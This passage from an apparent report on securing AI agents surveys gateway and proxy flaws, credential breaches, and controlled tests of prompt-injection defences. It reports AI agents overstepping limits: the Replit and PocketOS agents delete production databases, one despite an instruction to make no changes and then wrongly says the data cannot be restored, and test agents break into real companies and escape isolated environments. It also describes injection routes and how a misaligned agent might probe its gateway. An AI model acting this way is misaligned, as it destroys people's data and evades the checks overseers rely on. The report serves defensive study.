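| Istio (Envoy) | Proxy and service read path parameters differently | Mid-2026 | 5.3 to 7.5 | 1.29.7, 1.30.4 |
| agentgateway | One route's policy, another's connection | August 2026 | 8.1 | 1.4.0 |
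| Cilium | Inbound rules skipped within a machine | March 2026 | 5.4 | 1.17.14, 1.18.8, 1.19.2 |
| SPIRE | Wrong identity on Amazon | March 2021 | 6.8 | 0.11.3, 0.12.1 |
| SPIRE | Wrong identity on Amazon | April 2026 | Not given | 1.14.6 |
| SPIRE | Wrong identity on Azure | May 2026 | Not given | 1.15.1 |
| LiteLLM | Failed login accepted | July 2026 | 8.8 | 1.84.0 |
| Kyverno | Lookups with the engine's own authority | January 2026 | 9.9 | 1.15.3, 1.16.3 |
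| Kyverno | The same, in a neighbouring feature | April 2026 | 7.7 | 1.17.2 |

Kyverno's January patch added a check to one kind of lookup, but CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41068* reports that another kind had the same flaw. Path handling keeps failing because different people write the proxy and the services behind it, and either group can change how its code reads paths without telling the other.

### Defences that do not depend on one component

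The usual defense is to add a second check, so that a single flaw doesn't let a request through. If the service holding the data checks the caller's token and permissions itself, it can reject a request that the proxy misparsed. The second check has to be independent of the first, because two Envoy proxies in a row would probably misparse the same path in the same way.

Istio recommends sending all outbound traffic through an egress gateway, which is a separate proxy, and using Kubernetes network rules to block every other way out. If a hijacked agent gets around its own sidecar, the network rules still block the direct route. The Cilium flaws show that network rules can fail too, but an attacker would need to get past both the sidecar and the rules at the same time.

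Istio also recommends denying everything by default and writing rules that name what is allowed. Under such rules, if the proxy and the service interpret a path differently, a legitimate request will probably fail. That can cause an outage, but it is usually a smaller problem than a leak. Istio's 2021 bulletin described the upgrade as optional for companies whose path rules already followed the safer patterns.

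### Less time to patch

Companies have less and less time to install fixes. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents*, published in May 2026, states that AI models are cutting the time between a vulnerability and a working exploit from months to hours, though the announcement gives no measurements and Anthropic sells security products. Attackers can use a model to find flaws, or wait for a patch and work backwards to the flaw it repairs. Because of the second method, publishing a fix now puts pressure on everyone who hasn't installed it.

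A company that updates its proxies once a month installs each fix after an average wait of 15 days. It would always patch in time if attackers needed two months to write an exploit, but if they needed only six hours, it would be exposed for nearly the whole wait. Istio published five bulletins between March 10 and June 24, 2026, or about one every four weeks, so if exploits took six hours to write, a monthly schedule would leave a company exposed for much of the year.

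The record on a flaw can quickly go out of date, as it did for LiteLLM. MITRE published the login flaw on July 8, and the next day the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) marked it as having no known exploitation. On September 2, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are using, as eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* reports. The attacks may have begun well before then. CISA had already listed a different LiteLLM flaw in June, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

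Anthropic also says that models can already find serious flaws that human reviewers missed for years. A misaligned agent with that ability might search for flaws in its own gateway. A company would make that search easier by giving the agent access to the gateway's code and a place to run experiments. The bulletins and CVE records above do not attribute any attack to an agent.

An enforcement layer is hard to patch quickly because every agent's work passes through it. The company has to replace proxies without cutting off the services behind them, and test that stricter path handling doesn't break legitimate requests. Sometimes no patch exists yet. In mid-June, GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* listed an authentication flaw in Kuadrant's MCP gateway with a severity of 9.1 and no available fix. Until a fix arrives, a company needs a way to close the affected route or pause its agents.

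## What breaches and agent accidents show about lateral movement

An intruder with a valid credential does not need a flaw in the proxy, because the proxy lets the request through as designed. To limit such an intrusion, companies rely on segmentation, which divides their systems so that someone who gets into one part cannot move on to the next. In three well-documented breaches, hackers crossed those divisions with stolen or forged credentials. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents crossed similar divisions with no attacker involved.

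### A consumer key that opened government email

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of senior US officials, including the Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. Microsoft, which ran the mail service, calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to investigate major incidents.

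The group began with a stolen signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft's mail service accepted a login token if it carried a valid Microsoft signature, so anyone with a signing key could create a token in another person's name. When the review ended, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

Microsoft used separate keys for consumers and organizations, so this consumer key should not have worked on government mail. But customers had asked for a single list of valid keys, and Microsoft had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds apart. The mail service therefore accepted the key, and the group could open almost any mailbox on the service.

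Several ordinary controls were missing. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped that year after the process led to a major outage. It also had no alert for keys that were too old. Where possible, Google records each token in a database when issuing it, so a forged token has no matching record. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends separate keys for separate customers, so that one stolen key exposes only one customer.

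Identity systems for agents have the same weak point. Anyone who stole a SPIRE server's signing key could impersonate every program that the server covers. Separate servers with separate keys for finance and HR would limit the damage to one department. This only works if every service checks that a key is authorized to sign for the name presented, which Microsoft's mail service failed to do.

The group got into 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its key could have opened almost any mailbox, as well as other Microsoft applications. Microsoft believes the group limited itself, weighing what it wanted to read against the risk of discovery. Segmentation does not explain why the numbers were so small.

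The State Department, not Microsoft, found the intrusion. The department had paid extra for a log of mailbox access and had written its own rule to flag unusual entries. The rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated this alert anyway. Few if any of the other victims had bought that log. After Microsoft invalidated the key in late June, the group almost immediately went back to phishing for passwords, which suggests that invalidating the key worked.

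### A test application with access to corporate systems

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed a breach by a different group, Midnight Blizzard, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers first guessed the password of an old account in a test environment. According to BornCity's *How Midnight Blizzard hackers were able to penetrate Microsoft's email system*, the account required no proof of identity besides the password, although Microsoft urges its customers to require a second one.

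Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) describes how hackers moved from a test environment into the company's corporate email. They took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They also created more applications of their own. Microsoft warns that this technique can preserve an intruder's access even after the company shuts down the account first compromised, much as an agent's tokens can still work after the agent has been shut down.

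Microsoft traced the intrusion by combining its mail service's logs with what it already knew about the group's habits. Its first announcement covered the email accounts of senior staff and other sensitive accounts. Nearly two months later, it said the group had also reached source code and internal systems.

An agent's test version can create the same kind of link. Developers often give a prototype broad access to find out what it needs, and nobody has a strong reason to remove that access when the project ends. If the prototype's identity is still registered, its credentials keep renewing on schedule. Even a company that guards its production agents closely may have forgotten that the prototype exists.

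### A chatbot supplier that held its customers' tokens

The third breach came through Drift, a Salesloft product that powers AI chatbots on companies' websites. Customers connected Drift to other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records, and Drift stored an OAuth token for each connection. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens.

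*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the thieves' use of the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18. The thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys that could open other systems. Google's threat-intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

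Each customer had authorized Drift to read its Salesforce records, and Salesforce could not tell that someone else was using Drift's tokens. The thieves therefore did not need a flaw in Salesforce. Short-lived access tokens would not have helped much, because the thieves also stole refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens. They lost access on August 20, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

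Drift was dangerous because it held credentials for so many customers in one place, not because the chatbot's AI malfunctioned in any of these accounts. A company that sells agents to other companies will often hold a similar collection, and so will an agent gateway that stores the master credentials for every tool. The support records also contained passwords that people had pasted into them, which an agent that answers support questions would read in its normal work.

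### Agents that deleted databases

The next two cases involved no intruder. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted the application's production database. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible".

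The instruction to make no changes was only text in the agent's context, and nothing enforced it. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it by hand. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its tools for restoring data and added a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making any. Separating the databases is a basic form of segmentation. With separate databases and separate credentials, the agent could have ignored the instruction without touching the live data.

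Tom's Hardware reports that the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking". This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model produces a plausible answer when asked why it did something, and this agent had been wrong about whether the data could be restored. An investigator learns more by checking which credential the agent held and what the database allowed it to do.

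A similar accident hit PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, in April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* summarizes a public post about it by the startup's founder, Jeremy Crane. A coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its backups with one call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours.

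According to Crane, the token the agent used was created to manage web domains, but it allowed any operation in any environment, including deletion. Railway also kept these backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so a single deletion removed both. The request passed Railway's authorization check because the token had permission. An agent gateway with a rule against deleting storage could have blocked the call, but only if the agent could not obtain a token that worked without the gateway.

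PocketOS got its data back with Railway's help. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway changed its interface so that deletions now take full effect only after 48 hours, and said it would reconsider how finely customers can limit their tokens. The delay protects data whatever the cause of the deletion, whether a misreading, a planted instruction or an agent with the wrong goal, as long as the agent's token cannot also cancel the delay. It would not have helped the victims of the Drift theft, because nobody can undo the copying of data.

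This accident happened much faster than the breaches. The State Department noticed Storm-0558 about a month after the first known access, and the thieves in the Drift breach had at least ten days. The PocketOS agent finished in nine seconds. Even a five-minute token would have lasted more than 30 times as long as the agent needed, and no engineer could have read an alert in time. Against accidents this fast, a company has to rely on narrow permissions and a way to recover.

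### Test agents that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies reported that models had broken into real systems during security tests. No outside attacker was involved. The developers had told the agents to hack something, and the agents went beyond the test and entered systems nobody had given them access to.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the most detailed of the companies' reports. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access, affecting three organizations in all. The task was to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. The models were told that the test had no internet connection, but it did have one because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. When a model found a real company's systems, it generally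 mistook them for part of the exercise.

The models got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes. In the most serious case, four runs of one test extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry's security checks removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install. The model took credentials from the scanner and used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

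The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized this in all four of its runs and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real, although Anthropic says it had already gone further than the company would want. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Even if newer models stop more reliably, a control layer still has to contain the model in runs where it continues.

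Anthropic ran the tests on infrastructure that had no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. That boundary held, or at least there was no reported attempt to cross it. The infrastructure was not isolated from the internet, however, and neither Anthropic nor its partner had checked this carefully enough. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents. Anthropic itself found them in late July, although the earliest dated from April.

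It started looking because of a more serious case at OpenAI. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the breach first and blamed an autonomous agent without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models the following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. With secrets like these, an escaped agent can get into many systems.

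TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists further cases from August at Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It notes that in several, the models used an opening left by mistake, such as an internet connection. Company networks contain many such openings, and a capable agent searching for another way to finish its task may find them without being asked to look.

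Attackers also use agents deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations, and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had found good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks the agency had seen. The Microsoft and Salesloft breaches fit that finding, since the missing controls included routine key replacement and a second login factor.

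### Gaps in the incident record

These cases are a biased sample because unnoticed incidents go unreported. The companies that Claude entered would probably never have known if Anthropic had not reviewed its records. Successful segmentation is even less visible, since a company that traps an intruder on one test server has little to announce. The public record therefore contains mostly failures.

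Agent accidents are often thinly documented too. The PocketOS case rests largely on a post by the founder, who had reason to blame his suppliers. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, though it looks like an official record. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, and its count can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period.

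Companies' first announcements of a breach tend to be incomplete. In September 2023, Microsoft said that Storm-0558 had probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft realized soon afterwards that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. Salesloft's first notice asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention the stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out. Google's advisory on the theft at first repeated Salesloft's assurance that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. Two days later, Google told all Drift customers to treat every connected token as compromised.

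The hardest gap to fill is the lack of a comparison group. Measuring how much segmentation limits damage would require similar companies, with and without it, that faced similar intruders. Incident reports can't provide that comparison or show how often a missing security control did no harm.

### Where a boundary held

The Drift theft comes closest to a comparison, because the same thieves used tokens from the same supplier on two services. In Salesforce, the tokens let them export customer records, user lists and support cases in bulk. On August 9, they also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues state that the thieves could reach only accounts specifically connected to Drift, and no others in the same company.

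This is the clearest case of containment among these incidents. The thieves held valid tokens, but the limits on those tokens kept them out of the rest of each company's mail. However, the statement comes from Google, which was describing its own product, and the thieves may have been more interested in Salesforce to begin with. The difference between the two services still fits Red Hat's intersection rule, since someone who steals a narrowly authorized integration's token gets only the access that integration was granted.

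In all three breaches, the company or its customers had a boundary in place, and the intruders crossed it with a credential that worked on the other side. The boundary separated consumers from organizations in the first breach, a test environment from corporate systems in the second, and a supplier from its customers in the third. Blocking network connections would not have easily solved the problem, because the same connections carried legitimate mail and data. Segmentation therefore limits an intruder only where credentials stored in one segment don't work in another. A company can check for this by listing where it stores each credential and where that credential works. Any credential stored in a less protected place than the systems it opens deserves attention first.

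### The agent as a crossing

An agent that works with many systems connects them by design. Suppose a company isolates six systems in separate segments, then gives one agent access to all six. Data can move from one system to another whenever the agent can read the first and write to the second. Planted text can take the same route, so an instruction hidden in a support ticket can lead to a change in the payroll system. The number of these routes depends on how the company divides the access.

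| Arrangement | Routes from one system to another |
|---|---|
| No agent | 0 |
| One agent that reads and writes in all six | 30 |
| One agent that reads all six and writes in one | 5 |
| Three agents that each read and write in two | 6 |

The count unrealistically treats every route as equally dangerous, leaves out routes to the outside world, and ignores any other controls that might block a route. But it shows how much a company can gain by restricting where an agent can write, even if the agent needs to read everything.

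Under the three-agent arrangement, no single agent can complete a task that needs data from three systems, so the company will be tempted to let the agents pass messages to each other. An agent can follow an instruction planted in another agent's message, just as it could follow one planted in a support ticket. If all three agents can exchange messages freely, the 24 routes that the split removed come back.

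## Controlled tests of authorization around agents

Several researchers have tested authorization outside the model by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it, which gives them a comparison group that breach reports lack.

### Checking who sent the instruction

aiAuthZ, the external gateway that Kodathala built, is for agents that take messages from more than one person, such as an assistant in a shared chat channel. Anyone in the channel can write that the owner has approved something, and the model has no way to check. aiAuthZ therefore requires a signature on every user message, made with that user's secret key. The gateway records who sent the latest verified message in a session and applies that person's permissions to the tool calls that follow. It also checks arguments, such as file paths and payment recipients.

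Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios from Agents of Chaos, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks testing live agents for weaknesses. Each scenario gave the model dangerous tools, and Kodathala counted an attempt if the model made the dangerous call in at least one of five runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused in only three. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive model in the test, refused in four. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call from any model reached a tool. Each gateway decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for a call to the model.

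The perfect score follows almost directly from the setup. In every scenario, the gateway treated the sender as someone other than the owner, and the policy let only the owner use the tools that the attacks needed. Kodathala acknowledges that a policy that denies a tool will obviously block it. The result is valuable because the outcome was the same for every model, although the models behaved very differently. This test did not measure legitimate work.

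A content classifier, which labels text as safe or unsafe, flagged four of the eight attacks. Most of the attacks were ordinary requests from someone not authorized to make them, so their wording contained little to detect. With only eight prompts, though, one different verdict would have changed the classifier's score by 12.5 percentage points.

A smaller comparison isolates the effect of the identity check. On nine case studies from Agents of Chaos, the full gateway blocked all nine attacks, and a version that checked arguments but not the sender blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner was allowed to use. A policy that doesn't check the sender has to allow the tool for both or refuse it for both. Kodathala wrote the reduced version to imitate a competing design, so the result doesn't show how the gateway compares with an actual competing product.

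The identity check, like delegation, doesn't help if the owner's own agent reads a poisoned document. In that case, only the limits on arguments and call rates apply.

### Catching a hijacked agent on a supercomputer

Li and colleagues built AEGIS to catch hijacked agents on scientific clusters. It gives each job a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes it may use. A monitor on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system and sends a signed report every second to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. If the agent has broken a rule, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its file access, suspend it or shut it down.

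The tests covered four types of attack. In three, planted instructions reached the agent through shared data files, another job on the same machine, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, one agent left data where a second could collect it and send it out. AEGIS detected every type in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. The delay depended mostly on the reporting interval, because the attacks began halfway through it. With reports every ten seconds, detection took five seconds.

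The attacks had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes by the time AEGIS detected them. That is very little of a research dataset, but an access key fits in 50 bytes. Detection also can't undo a deletion, so AEGIS would not have stopped the single call that erased PocketOS's database.

Li and colleagues tested four alternatives to AEGIS on the same attack records. Network data-loss prevention, file auditing and strict sandboxing each detected two of the four attack types, and analyzing each agent separately detected none. AEGIS did better because it combines several specialized checks. When the researchers switched off any one check, AEGIS missed exactly the attack that check was designed to detect. An attack that none of the checks covers might therefore get through.

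AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions in six workflows. Even if those actions were a random sample, the actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 7% per action, which would be far too high for a busy cluster. The verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time, but the monitor made file reads take 28% longer in a stress test that only read files. The method description specifies the hardware but no language model, so the results are better evidence about the detector than about how agents behave.

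*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a design that narrows an agent's permissions when the evidence behind them no longer applies. For example, if a trading agent was tested only in calm markets and prices become volatile, the system lowers the agent's limits, and a checkpoint rejects any unsent order approved under the old limits. Scenario tests with a simulated broker showed that both steps worked as designed, but they did not measure how many attacks the system stops or how much work it blocks. The Kubernetes framework and Beyond Zero also lack these measurements, so the comparison below leaves out all three.

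### AgentDojo and its aging scores

Most of the remaining tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes its four simulated settings: banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work with email, calendars and files. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's task, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker's instruction is hidden in something a tool returns to the agent. AgentDojo checks whether the agent completed each task, and researchers report the share of user tasks completed, called utility, and the share of attacks that succeeded.

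The early attack scores are now mostly outdated. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In July 2026, Kodathala ran 20 banking pairs on Claude Fable 5 and on Gemini 3 Flash, and no attack succeeded against either, even without a defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a success rate below 10% for AgentDojo's standard attack on an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

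Newer models resist these attacks, but attackers can write others. *AutoDojo* generates new attacks instead of reusing a fixed set. It tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter called PIGuard, which stopped all the standard attacks. The generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, and 13.2% of the time in banking. The filter also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 89.5% to 54.4%.

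Larger tests also show that current models remain vulnerable. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites one with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which every model complied with some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. It also cites a benchmark that found rates of 13% to 43% across six leading models.

An agent's vulnerability also depends on how much the user leaves it to decide. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. Open-ended tasks are also the hardest to write a tight policy for.

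In Kodathala's AgentDojo test, no attack succeeded even without the aiAuthZ gateway. With it, utility in the absence of an attack fell from 100% to 80% on both models, because its list of known payees blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. If one blocked payment lowers the score by 20 points, the score covers only about five tasks. The gateway also blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, but Kodathala notes that any policy with the same payee list would have blocked them, with or without the identity check.

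### Permissions written for each task

Kasselman and colleagues left open how to turn a task into a list of permissions. In Progent, Shi and colleagues give this job to a language model:

1. The model reads the user's request before the agent has seen any outside material. It writes rules that specify which tools the agent may call and with which arguments.
2. As the agent works, the model proposes changes to the rules. It might restrict Slack messages to one recipient after the agent learns the user's Slack name.
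3. A solver compares the old and new rules, much as Cedar's analysis does. Progent automatically accepts changes that only remove permissions. Changes that add any need approval.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email, and the list says to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack. The agent needs extra permissions to do this, so Progent requests approval. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Even if that instruction fools the model that writes the rules, adding permission to send email would also require approval, which the approver can refuse.

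With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten other scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. These results don't depend on good human judgement, because Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every addition to the policy. When a careful reviewer checked the first policy and every addition, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes needed approval.

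Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which was based on the user's request alone and reduced successful attacks to 2.5% without later changes. A fixed policy like this suits tasks that the user describes clearly. Most of the failures on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

Progent also helped models that were already fairly resistant. With Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced successful attacks from 6.8% to 0.5%.

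### Policies that remember earlier calls

Muruaga's system records what an agent has done in a session and forbids certain combinations of actions. A rule against sending anything out after reading HR files is a simple case, but the system handles longer sequences too. It also compares each call with a purpose that the user or operator declares at the start.

To test the policy independently of the model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into the agent's run after the agent's first legitimate call. This simulates an attack that has already misled the model. The test used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 609 task-attack pairs from AgentDojo.

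| Type of attack | Succeeded without the policy | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding false calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's call was the same type of action as the user's task, so the policy could not distinguish between them. In the other four, Muruaga had not listed reading and then deleting as a forbidden combination.

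Muruaga measured the lost work separately, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairs. Utility fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. With simulated approval, utility on Slack tasks fell from 73% to 60%, but travel tasks were unaffected. At least 99% of decisions took 0.24 milliseconds or less on an otherwise idle laptop, excluding network time.

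One missing rule can let many attacks through. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the complete list of forbidden combinations stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. After Muruaga removed one combination, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The policy was also much weaker against attacks that needed only one harmful call, 60.4% of which got through. Rules about sequences therefore need to be combined with checks on each call's arguments.

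*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) moves the limits into the core of the operating system. seL4 is a small kernel of about 10,000 lines, and machine-checked proofs show that certain configurations enforce their access rules correctly. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment and can contact another only with a capability, the kind of reference that Hardy recommended in 1988. In Alhindi's example, a team of agents pays a company's suppliers. The agent that reads suppliers' emails has no capability to pay anyone, and one agent must approve each payment before another sends it.

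On AgentDojo, these limits reduced successful attacks from 48% to 7% without a significant loss of completed tasks. Alhindi also tested an attacker who controls the agent's code. The kernel blocked 73% of those attacks, so 27% succeeded, compared with 7% when the attacker could only plant text. This suggests that part of the protection in the first test came from the model ignoring the planted text.

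The approving agent can still approve a false invoice. Alhindi's system also fixes every permission before it starts, which suits a team with one regular job but not an agent with open-ended work.

### The results side by side

The attack figures below give the success rate without the control, then with it. The last column gives the main reason not to compare a result directly with the others.

| Source | Agent and test | Successful attacks | Useful work | Why it is hard to compare |
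|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodathala | 15 models, 8 scenarios | 0–75%, then 0% | Not measured | Policy forbids the tools the attacks need |
| Kodathala | 2 models, AgentDojo banking | 0%, then 0% | 100%, then 80% | No successful attacks to prevent |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 39.9%, then 1.0% | About the same | Older, more vulnerable model |
| Muruaga | Claude Haiku 4.5, AgentDojo | Manipulation: 90.5%, then 12.1% | 8.6 or 13.9 points lower, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Researcher inserts the attack call |
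| Alhindi | AgentDojo on seL4 | 48%, then 7% | No significant loss | Permissions fixed before the system starts |
| Li and colleagues | 4 types of attack on a cluster machine | Detects all 4 types | No alerts on 42 harmless actions | Detects attacks after they begin |

The 75% in the first row comes from Qwen3 Max, which completed only four of the eight scenarios. Among the models that completed all eight, the highest rate was 62%.

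Muruaga made one direct comparison, running Progent with handwritten policies on the same model. Both systems stopped every attack in the settings where the comparison was possible. Task completion was also similar. The agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks with Progent, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% with Muruaga's system.

Checking a rule takes negligible time compared with a model's response. A gateway that must contact another service takes longer, and Kodathala cites a median of 53 milliseconds for a competing design that uses a cloud registry. Progent probably adds more delay than that, because it calls a language model to write and update the rules. Human approval would take longer still, but Muruaga used a simulated approver and did not measure that wait.

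### Weaknesses in the tests

In several of these tests, the person who wrote the policy also chose or adapted the attacks. Kodathala wrote the gateway, its policy, the adapted scenarios and the reduced versions used for comparison. Muruaga tested the policies for each AgentDojo setting and corrected errors before the final runs. Both papers disclose this, but a company won't have seen the attacks when it writes its policy. The jump from 0% to 39.9% on InjecAgent after one omission suggests how much that difference could matter.

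Some of the figures are fragile because the samples are small. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares broad permissions with permissions for a single task, using six AgentDojo tasks and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. The narrower permissions reduced the attack score by 58.3 percentage points when both versions of a run shared the same steps until the policies led to different outcomes, and by 33.3 points when the runs were independent.

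Each group contained only 12 runs, so the reductions amount to seven and four runs. A third of all runs ended because the model made invalid decisions, often inventing arguments for a tool. An agent that can't use its tools properly may fail to carry out an attack for reasons unrelated to authorization.

Few of the tests include attackers who adapt to the defense. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, including an automated search for effective wording, and report only marginal increases in attack success. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants with full knowledge of the system, which blocked 23 of them. The one that succeeded read data in one session and sent it out in the next, because the system's memory covers only one session. *AutoDojo*'s results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro show that an adaptive attack can beat a filter that blocked every standard attack, but a filter that reads text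 is easier to mislead than a fixed rule about payees.

The tests also mostly avoid the problems of real infrastructure. Kodathala and Muruaga inserted their policy checks directly into AgentDojo's tool loop, so every call passed through them. Many of the published flaws in meshes and gateways came from unguarded network routes or from a second program interpreting a request differently, and the benchmark has neither. A benchmark can therefore show that a rule is well chosen, but not that a company has enforced it everywhere.

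None of these tests used a service mesh or a real company's permissions, which may include years of exceptions and forgotten accounts. Muruaga's four settings each had 11 to 32 tools. Kodathala connected the gateway to a real agent program on a separate machine, and the gateway refused a shell command. Kodathala did not run a full destructive attack because it could have caused real damage. Li and colleagues measured detection on one real machine and used controlled simulations to estimate the overhead with up to 500 agents. Alhindi ran seL4 on emulated hardware.

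### Manipulation, mistakes and misalignment

Nearly all of these tests involve an attacker manipulating the agent, and very few cover mistakes the agent makes on its own. The closest cases are in Kodathala's set. In one, only one of six models started an endless loop, and a rate limit stopped it. In another, a model could respond excessively to the owner's request. None of the six attempted this, and the gateway would not have covered it because the owner had permission. No test measured how often authorization stops an agent from deleting the wrong database by mistake, although Replit and PocketOS both had that kind of accident.

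None of the tests used a misaligned agent. Muruaga's inserted calls and Alhindi's attacker-controlled code come closest, because in both cases the control has to work without relying on the model. These tests provide better evidence about misalignment than a test in which the model may ignore the planted text.

But both tests draw on attacks that a benchmark specifies in advance. Muruaga acknowledges that inserting one call does not represent an adversary who mixes harmful and legitimate calls over many steps, or who changes tactics after a refusal. A misaligned agent could do both, and could also wait for a new session, as in the one variant that got past Muruaga's system. To test for this, researchers would have to give an agent a hidden goal, enough time to pursue it and a realistic network in which some routes might be unguarded.

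## What audit logs record about an agent, and what they miss

A company investigating an incident has only the logs it chose to keep, whereas researchers running a controlled test can keep a complete record of every run. A single action by an agent can leave entries in several of the company's logs.

Suppose Maria, who works in customer support, asks an agent to summarize a letter. An impostor posing as customer 4417 wrote the letter and hid an instruction in it to change the bank account that receives the customer's refunds. The agent reads the letter and calls a tool named update_customer with the impostor's account number. Policy allows the call because support staff update customer details every day. Weeks later, the real customer asks where a refund went.

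### Five records of one change

The agent's call passes through a mesh proxy to the agent gateway, which queries a policy engine and forwards the call to a tool server. The tool server updates the customer database. The table shows what each component typically records. Its fourth row uses Kubernetes as an example of a system that logs the changes made to it.

| Record | Usual fields | Fields that need extra settings | Who could alter or suppress it |
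|---|---|---|---|
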